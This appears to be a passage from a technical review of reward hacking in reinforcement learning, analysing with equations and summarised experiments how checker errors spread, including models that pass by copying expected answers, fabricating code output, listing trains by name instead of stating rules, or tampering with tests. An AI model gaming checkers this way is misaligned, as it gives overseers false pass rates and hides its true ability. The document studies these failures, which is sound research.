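A rollout is an output that the model writes during training. Suppose a run has 500 steps, each with 64 prompts and 4 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 128,000 rollouts. If one behaviour passes the checker on every prompt and has a constant probability of 10⁻⁴ per rollout, it should appear about 13 times, or once every 39 steps. The chance that it never appears is about three in a million. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the chance that it appears at least once is 12%.

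An error that works on only one prompt is much harder to find. If the training set has 10,000 prompts, each comes up about three times and gets about 13 rollouts in the whole run, so an error with b = 10⁻⁴ on that prompt has a 0.13% chance of appearing. If every prompt has its own such error, the run still contains about 13 wrong passes, but they fall on about 13 different prompts. Each prompt returns only after about 156 steps, so the model gets few chances to repeat what worked. The two-entry list is an error of this kind, but the general habit of copying expected answers from the tests can appear in any of the 128,000 rollouts.

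Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this kind of arithmetic predicts which error a model learns first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied the number of rollouts per step by the probability that the model writes the pattern and by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. This product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of wrong passes per step.

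The original model almost never wrote these patterns, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained them at different rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, at least one pattern then spread, meaning that the share of all outputs that contained it and were wrongly passed rose by at least 5 percentage points. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

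Their results also show that finding an error is not enough for it to spread. Before the fine-tuning, 19 of 174,760 outputs, about one in 9,200, fitted any of the 14 patterns. In a run whose starting model had not seen the patterns in fine-tuning, 5 of 76,800 rollouts fitted one, and none of the patterns spread. In the main runs where a pattern spread, it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. Unless early rewards made the pattern more common, earning 234 rewards at one output in 9,200 and 256 rollouts per step would take more than 8,000 steps, even if the judge accepted every instance.

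Training can also make an error more common before the error itself brings any extra reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs with biased judges in which hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and began later for biases less closely related to real success at the task. When a habit often accompanies good work, rewarding the work also reinforces the habit, so the model soon produces it more often.

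### What a rare pass is worth

In a GRPO group of G rollouts with m passes, the mean reward is m/G and the standard deviation is √(m(G − m))/G. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of √((G − m)/m), and each fail gets −√(m/(G − m)).

| Passes among 8 rollouts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
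| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In a group of eight, a lone pass gets 2.65 times the advantage that each pass gets when four pass. Some implementations, including the one Lyu and colleagues used, divide by G − 1 when computing the variance, which lowers a lone pass's advantage from 2.65 to 2.47. The model learns nothing from groups in which all eight pass or all eight fail, because every reward equals the mean.

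Gupta and Joshi describe two variants that change this step. DAPO discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone pass among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 0.875, while each pass gets 0.5 if four of the eight pass. The lone pass still gets more, but only 1.75 times as much.

The advantage of a wrong pass thus depends on the other rollouts in its group. On a hard prompt where nothing else passes, it gets the full 2.65. The strong model in the earlier example writes correct, accepted programs 97% of the time. When it writes the two-entry list, the other seven rollouts all pass in 81% of groups, and the list's advantage is then zero. Averaged over all groups, the list's advantage is about 0.08. Each correct program has the same average, so these updates don't favour the list over correct programs.

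Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the original model solved 17% of the time, with easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, a pattern spread on the hard problems and none did on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. A pattern spread on the hard problems with an exposure of only 1.92 wrong passes per step, while some patterns on the easy problems had exposures of up to 9.4 and didn't spread.

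They attribute this to the size of the advantage, which was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. The sign of the advantage probably matters too, because an output is reinforced on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the others in the group. A string that passes 60% of the time is well above average on the hard problems but below average on the easy ones.

### When every wrong output has the same chance of passing

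Rad and colleagues sort a model's outputs on one prompt into a few recurring kinds, some correct and some wrong. They describe training with the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here pᵢ is the probability of kind i, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness over all outputs. A kind becomes more common if its fitness is above average and less common if it is below. A kind with zero probability stays at zero, so in this model training cannot produce a new kind of output.

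Under GRPO, fitness comes from the average advantage. If the checker's errors are random, correct outputs have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by J/σ, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. With a learning rate of η, the total probability w of wrong outputs then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η(J/σ)w²(1 − w)²,

multiplied by a positive factor that depends on how evenly the probability is spread among the correct kinds and among the wrong ones.

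The sign of J determines whether wrong outputs become more or less common, as it does with a KL penalty. But without a penalty, they die out completely if J is positive and take over completely if it is negative. If J is zero, their probability drifts in no consistent direction. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends.

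They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They used test suites to get the true verdicts, then flipped some at random. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, accuracy was about 12.8%.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Accuracy after training |
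|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J, and a J only slightly below zero was enough to ruin the model. The runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy checkers would eventually reach the same accuracy as training with the perfect one.

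At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation can explain this, at least early in training. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so J/σ is about 2.3 times as large when all the errors are false negatives.

Random flips give every wrong output the same chance of passing, as the result requires. With a real test suite, a false positive rate of 1% more likely means that about 1% of the wrong programs pass every time. Those programs have above-average fitness, so they become more common while the other wrong programs disappear. The false positive rate then rises, because it is an average over the wrong programs the model currently writes. J can therefore start close to 1 and later turn negative, even if the tests don't change. Rad and colleagues note that their equation allows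 for error rates that change over time, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

### An illustration: one wrong output that always passes

In this invented example, the fitness of each kind of output is its chance of passing, and the plain replicator equation applies. As in the earlier example with a time limit, correct leap-year programs pass with probability τ = 0.9, while the two-entry list always passes. At the start, half of the model's programs are correct and one in 10,000 is the list. The rest are wrong and always fail.

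The logarithm of each kind's probability grows at a rate equal to its own chance of passing minus the average. When one logarithm is subtracted from another, the average cancels, so the log-ratio of the list to the correct programs grows at the rate

1 − τ.

It starts at ln(b/p), where p is the starting probability of the correct programs and b that of the list. The two are therefore equally common after a time of

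ln(p/b)/(1 − τ),

which is 8.52/0.1, or about 85 units. One unit is the time in which an output that always passes gains a factor of 2.7 on one that always fails.

| Time | Correct programs | Two-entry list | Other wrong programs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.01% | 49.99% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.00% | 90.3% |
| 85 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0.00% | 95.0% |
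| 100 | 18.5% | 81.5% | 0.00% | 98.2% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.00% | 100.0% |

For the first 10 units, training works almost perfectly. J starts at 0.90 and turns negative after about 11 units, when the list makes up more than nine-tenths of the remaining wrong programs. Accuracy then falls to almost zero while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see no warning. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the checker's verdicts are the only feedback, the training record would be the same whether or not some of the accepted outputs were wrong, so no monitor that relies only on the record can distinguish the two cases.

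The takeover time depends much more on τ than on b. If better tests make the list a hundred times rarer, it takes 131 units instead of 85 to become as common as correct programs. If a longer time limit halves the failures among correct programs, it takes 170. If correct programs always pass, τ is 1 and the ratio stays at one list for every 5,000 correct programs. Fixing the checker's false negatives can therefore protect better against a rare false positive than making that false positive rarer.

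Lyu and colleagues observed takeovers of this kind between two wrong patterns. In four runs, they fine-tuned the model to write pattern A often and pattern B less often. The judge accepted B more readily. A was the first to spread in all four runs. In three, B began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced A by step 300. In the fourth, the model had stopped writing B, so the judge's preference for it made no difference.

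A KL penalty stops this process partway. Running the replicator equation for time t with fixed fitnesses gives exactly the policy that is best under a KL penalty of β = 1/t. The list therefore ends up more common than the correct programs only if β is below 0.0117, which corresponds to the 85 units in the example. At β = 0.02, the list ends up at about 3%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the penalty, as in Mroueh's fixed-point formula, so a developer using GRPO would need a larger β for the same protection.

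### How real training differs

The logarithm in the takeover time comes from the plain replicator equation, in which a kind's log-probability grows at the same rate however rare it is. In an ordinary policy gradient, an output contributes to an update only when the model samples it, so a rare output gets little reinforcement. The GRPO equation therefore has w²(1 − w)² where the replicator equation has w(1 − w).

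The difference is large for rare errors. Suppose every output other than the list is correct and τ is again 0.9. Under the replicator equation, the list becomes as likely as all the correct outputs combined after 92 units. Under the policy-gradient version, without division by the standard deviation, this takes about 50,000 units. If the list starts out a hundred times rarer, takeover takes about a hundred times longer under the policy-gradient version, but only 50% longer under the replicator equation.

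The runs by Lyu and colleagues look more like the policy-gradient version, because the step at which a pattern spread was almost exactly inversely proportional to its exposure. But even the lowest exposure at which a pattern spread corresponds to the checker wrongly passing 0.75% of outputs at the start, so the runs provide little evidence about errors that start at one in 10,000.

Equal acceptance does not guarantee a fixed ratio either. Moya and colleagues give an example with one correct kind, one wrong kind that passes and one kind that fails, in which the model has a separate adjustable score for each. If the checker accepts every correct output, the log-ratio of wrong passes to correct ones changes at the rate

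(1 − s)(b − a),

where a, b and s are the current probabilities. Whichever accepted kind is already more common therefore gains on the other. On most prompts this works against a rare error. On a prompt that the model almost never solves, b may exceed a, and the error then gains even though correct outputs never fail.

The chance that a correct output passes can also change during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a training setup that always rewards one answer, right or wrong, and rewards the other more, but only if it comes with a valid proof. In the main task, the model must say whether a statement follows from a set of rules. When the statement doesn't follow, the model can wrongly answer that it does and get the guaranteed reward, or attempt the correct answer with a proof.

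Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine pairs of training runs in which the wrong answer had the higher expected reward at the start. In one run of each pair, a lottery rewarded the correct answer at a fixed rate, whether or not the proof was valid, and all nine models ended up giving the wrong answer at least 80% of the time. In the other run, a real checker graded the proofs, and five of the nine models still gave the correct answer at least 60% of the time at the end, because their proofs improved before they stopped attempting them. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between better attempts and fewer attempts.

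Improvement can win that race because a valid proof earns a higher reward than the wrong answer. With a pass/fail reward, a correct output can at best pass every time, which stops the error from gaining but doesn't reverse its earlier gains. In the replicator illustration, suppose the model learns to write faster programs, and their failure rate falls from 10% by a factor of 2.7 every T units. The list's total gain in log-ratio is then 0.1T, so the list never becomes as common as the programs if T is less than 85.

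Gupta and Joshi, who survey work up to September 2026, say the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues supply part of that theory by deriving an exact condition for the wrong share of accepted outputs to grow at a given moment. It depends on whether the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted outputs over correct ones. This can happen when the wrong outputs are an easier version of the same behaviour. But the condition assumes exact gradients and a checker that accepts every correct output, and it can hold at one step and fail at the next, so it doesn't predict how a run will end.

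In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted the step at which half of the rollouts exploited a loophole. Models that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner. The order of the prompts, the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt and chance all affected the timing. The median step over five runs of a training recipe differed from the median over five more runs of the same recipe by 24% on average.

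They then built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct, exploiting and other outputs on each prompt. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they used it to predict the median for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes, with an average error of 11%. Using more rollouts per prompt and training on easy prompts before hard ones both made the takeover happen earlier. Reordering the same prompts let Deng and colleagues train for almost twice as long before exploitation became dominant.

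## Training runs with faulty checkers: which errors spread

Results from experiments on training with faulty checkers seem to conflict. In some, a model learns almost normally even though the checker gives the wrong verdict on 40% of the problems. In others, a checker that accepts any answer containing one particular word ruins the model. Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error explains most of these conflicts.

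### Flipping rewards at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. The model wrote four answers to each problem. For each problem, the researchers reversed the rewards of all four answers with a set probability, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.9% with no rewards reversed, and at 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of problems. Training failed when the share was 50%.

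Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show why so much noise can be harmless. In GRPO, reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.4, the average update still has the right direction but only a fifth of its usual size, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. For these flips, 1 − 2p equals J, the quantity whose sign decides the outcome in Rad and colleagues' model. Lv and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO, but flipping still multiplies the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers by 1 − 2p.

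Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Without noise, the average reward on held-out tasks late in training was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, it stayed within 1 percentage point of this. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The estimates are rough, since the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

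Flipping the rewards of single outputs did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of outputs lowered the best held-out reward from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Lv and colleagues had expected single-output flips to make little difference. One likely reason for the gap is that when every program in a group fails, flipping the whole group makes every program pass, which still gives no training signal. But if each of eight failing programs has a separate 10% chance of a false pass, at least one will pass 57% of the time and receive a large advantage.

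This tolerance for noise has limits. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of problems had reversed rewards. They also cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gains by Qwen models on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a checker is good enough.

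More importantly, neither experiment gives the checker a blind spot, because the flips do not depend on an answer's content. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

### Errors with a pattern

Egashira and colleagues gave a checker errors that a model could learn. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions, with four answers to each. The faulty checker rejected correct answers only when the error being tested was a false negative. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions.

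| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

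Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level reached without checker errors. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

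In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. When the checker accepted near misses, by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed. The answers within nearly every group then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

Rewarding the keywords "Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes because each keyword came with its own way of answering. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote code, made up the code's output and gave that as its answer. In one example it answered −33.054 when the correct result was 79.637. Before training, the Qwen model could solve at least 86% of the questions at least once in 16 tries. After training with the "python" error, it could solve only 4%.

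The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. It did not hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training and so was unaffected by that error.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why some keywords stall training and others ruin it, Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger relates to correct work. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is

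C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y),

where Sₜ is the set of sampled outputs that contain t, the sum runs over that set, and A*(y) is the advantage that output y would receive from a perfect checker. Suppose half of the answers in every group are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If 70% of the answers containing a phrase are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If only 30% are correct, it is −0.4.

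They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. These four runs show the main pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
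| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarded phrases that tended to accompany correct answers spread and caused a plateau, whether or not they were common at the start. The model rewarded for "to the result" used the phrase whenever it added a number, which didn't make the sum wrong. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Less common phrases linked to wrong answers tended to die out, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

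"Let me verify" died out even though the checker accepted it every time, partly because the checker also accepted correct answers every time, and these were more common from the start. In the earlier example by Moya and colleagues, the more common of two kinds of accepted output gains on the other. As accuracy rises, every answer passes in more groups, and in those groups an answer with the phrase earns no more than one without it. A phrase linked to wrong answers also becomes rarer as the model learns to avoid those answers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because "reason step by" also started out less common than correct answers, yet it took over. Copying the prompt may be easier to learn than doing the sum.

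Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The two phrases with negative values look more like cases on either side of a threshold. One was about twice as frequent as the other and led to a complete collapse, while the less frequent one was almost harmless.

In a similar case outside arithmetic, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%, presumably because the phrases usually accompany sound reasoning. It then declined, as the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space to give one. The correlation between a reward's trigger and correct work, measured before training, can therefore weaken once the model produces the trigger far more often.

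### Narrower errors and unreliable ones

One experiment shows that a checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and halved its accepted range, keeping only the part above the right value or only the part below. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo.

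They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's estimates land within 5 of whatever number it aims for. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 always passes, so the model gains no reward by aiming elsewhere. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 fails about half the time and aiming for 105 always passes, so the model is rewarded for consistently overestimating.

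The outcome also depends on how reliably the checker accepts the trigger. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with a perfect checker. This agrees with the replicator arithmetic, in which a wrong output that passes less often than correct ones becomes less common relative to them.

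Some triggers are hard for a model to produce reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range, the share of wrong answers that passed usually stayed below 30%. It rose further when the range was wide or close to the natural length of the model's answers.

Where training would have plateaued, using an accurate checker at every tenth step mostly reduced the problem to a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the trigger usually remained, and the model learned to combine it with correct work.

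Every phrase in the 60 or so runs was fairly common from the start, appearing in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers. With 256 answers per step, a phrase at 5% appears about 13 times in every step, as often as the one-in-10,000 error in the earlier example appeared in a whole run of the same size. The less common phrases linked to wrong answers died out, which suggests that much rarer ones would too, but the experiment didn't test this.

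### A real test suite with real gaps

Zhang studied errors that nobody had planted. Five pairs of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks. In each pair, one run used the original tests as the reward and the other used the extended suite. The runs were otherwise identical, with 400 training steps and no KL penalty. Before starting, Zhang registered the main comparison and set the largest acceptable loss at 1.5 percentage points.

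The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extended tests. But on 292 held-out tasks scored with the extended tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse on average, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points, half the margin. The training reward alone would have overstated the models' ability, but the weak tests did little measurable damage to it.

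About half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended suite had real bugs. The share was 45% and 63% in two other model families, though Zhang audited the 63% figure less thoroughly. Correct verdicts from the original tests therefore do not explain why the held-out difference was small.

Wrong passes were concentrated on certain tasks, which could be identified before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and measured how many failed the extended tests. The result had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrong passes during training. On tasks where this check had found a problem, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

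### Selection or learned exploitation

Zhang's evidence favours selection over learned exploitation as the source of the wrong programs that earned reward. Selection means the checker passes errors the model already makes, whereas in learned exploitation, training makes those errors more common among the passing programs or teaches the model new ones.

Programs that failed the extended suite made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are close to the 15.3% among the untrained model's passes. This matches the exact solutions, in which the wrong share of passes stays at b/s when correct and wrong passes earn equal rewards.

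The untrained models made the same mistakes. For 11 errors that recurred throughout training, Zhang measured how often each error's characteristic wrong result appeared among the wrong programs that passed. For nine of the 11, that share was at least as high in the untrained models as in the trained ones. The model also did not settle on a single wrong program that passed. On the task with the largest persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

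Training could have favoured the errors, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extended suite, so those programs received all the positive advantage. Yet the share of these groups did not grow, even in new runs of 800 steps with two other model families. For one family, the test was sensitive enough that substantial growth is unlikely. For the other, the test would have missed a rise of about 4 points over the run about 63% of the time.

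The runs were small, however. The reported counts imply that each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, or about 26 per task over roughly three visits, while Egashira and colleagues' longest runs produced 128,000 answers. Three visits give a model little opportunity to reinforce a wrong program for a particular task. The models also improved by less than 3 points on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a noticeable part of the gain.

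Zhang also looked for changes too small to show up in the programs themselves. In two model families, Zhang found no sign that training had raised the probability of wrong passes more than that of correct ones, but the test could not detect differences smaller than 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token. Over a 200-token program, differences of that size add up to 0.2 to 0.5 nats, so the odds of a wrong pass could have risen by 20% to 60% undetected. Such an increase would not make a rare error common in 400 steps, but it could matter if it continued through a much longer run.

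### Errors that took over

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found an error that didn't spread until halfway through training. Each task describes some trains and states which ones go east. The model must find a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the model's rule gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule.

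A stricter checker also renames the trains before testing the rule, so that a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B twice for about 500 steps, once with each checker, and recorded both checkers' scores throughout. In the run rewarded by the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run rewarded by the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

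Lists of names were probably rare at the start of training. Helff and colleagues do not report how often the starting model wrote them, but the released version of OLMo-3 7B wrote none in 1,000 tasks, which suggests a frequency below about 0.3%. This is only a rough guide, because the released version was trained differently. The released version almost never found a valid rule for tasks in the harder half of the benchmark. On such tasks, a list would often be the only answer in its group to pass and would receive the largest possible advantage. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 lists were answers to tasks in the harder half.

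A larger model shows the same effect of longer training, though less directly. OLMo-3 32B wrote no lists in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, wrote 13. The training comparison itself covers one kind of task and one model size, so it does not show how often other errors would spread.

Gupta and Joshi describe other runs in which models that could tamper with the tests learned to cheat. In one study, six models first learned to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six had begun to cheat, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off. The survey also covers several runs in which models trained against language-model judges came to produce mostly wrong outputs that the judges accepted.

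According to the survey, the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### What the comparisons can separate

| Error | Frequency before training | Same behaviour works on every prompt? | Link to correct work | Training length | Result |
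|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To the result" | 12.1% of answers | Yes | Positive | Up to 300 steps | Spread, accuracy stalled |
| "Reason step by" | 12.8% of answers | Yes | Negative | Up to 300 steps | Spread, accuracy collapsed |
| "Let me verify" | 5.9% of answers | Yes | Negative | Up to 300 steps | Died out |
| Gaps in MBPP tests | 15.3% of passes | Mostly no | Not measured | 400 or 800 steps | Share did not grow |
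| Listing trains by name | Probably below 0.3% | Yes | Not measured | 500 steps | Spread from about step 250 |
| Cheating learned by imitation | 1.2% of imitated solutions | Yes | Not measured | Began within 100 steps | Spread in two of six models |

The initial error rate cannot explain these results by itself. Of two phrases with almost the same frequency, one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse, and halving the range of accepted near misses made the outcome worse. Systematic errors do not always spread either. A wrong MBPP program passes every time the model submits it, yet such programs did not become a larger share of the passes.

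The link to correct work has the best evidence, because the phrase experiments compared triggers of similar frequency with the same model, task and algorithm. But the researchers did not randomly assign phrases to ways of answering. Some ways of answering may have been easier to learn, which could account for part of the difference.

Results from the MBPP tests and the train tasks may differ because a single behaviour, listing names, passes on every train task. Each success therefore reinforces a habit that the model can use again, whereas a wrong program for one MBPP task usually gets no reward on the other 249. But the two experiments also differ in model size, difficulty and amount of training. A direct test would train the same model on the same tasks twice, once with a single loophole shared by all the tasks and once with separate loopholes that are equally common at the start.

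Training length is also hard to separate from the other factors. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 250, they would have seen almost no difference between the two checkers. Zhang's 800-step runs make rapid growth unlikely for that model and those tests, but they had only about 51 programs per task, so they provide little evidence about a run that returns to each task hundreds of times.

Some cases fall between selection and learned exploitation. The phrases that Egashira and colleagues studied were already in the base model's answers, and training made some of them far more common. The errors in Zhang's experiment were also in the base model's answers, but their share did not grow. Finding an error in the base model therefore shows where it came from, but not whether training will spread it.

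None of these experiments tracks an error from a measured base probability of one in 10,000. The train tasks may come closest, but confirming this would require counting the lists in a large sample from the starting model and in every batch up to step 250.
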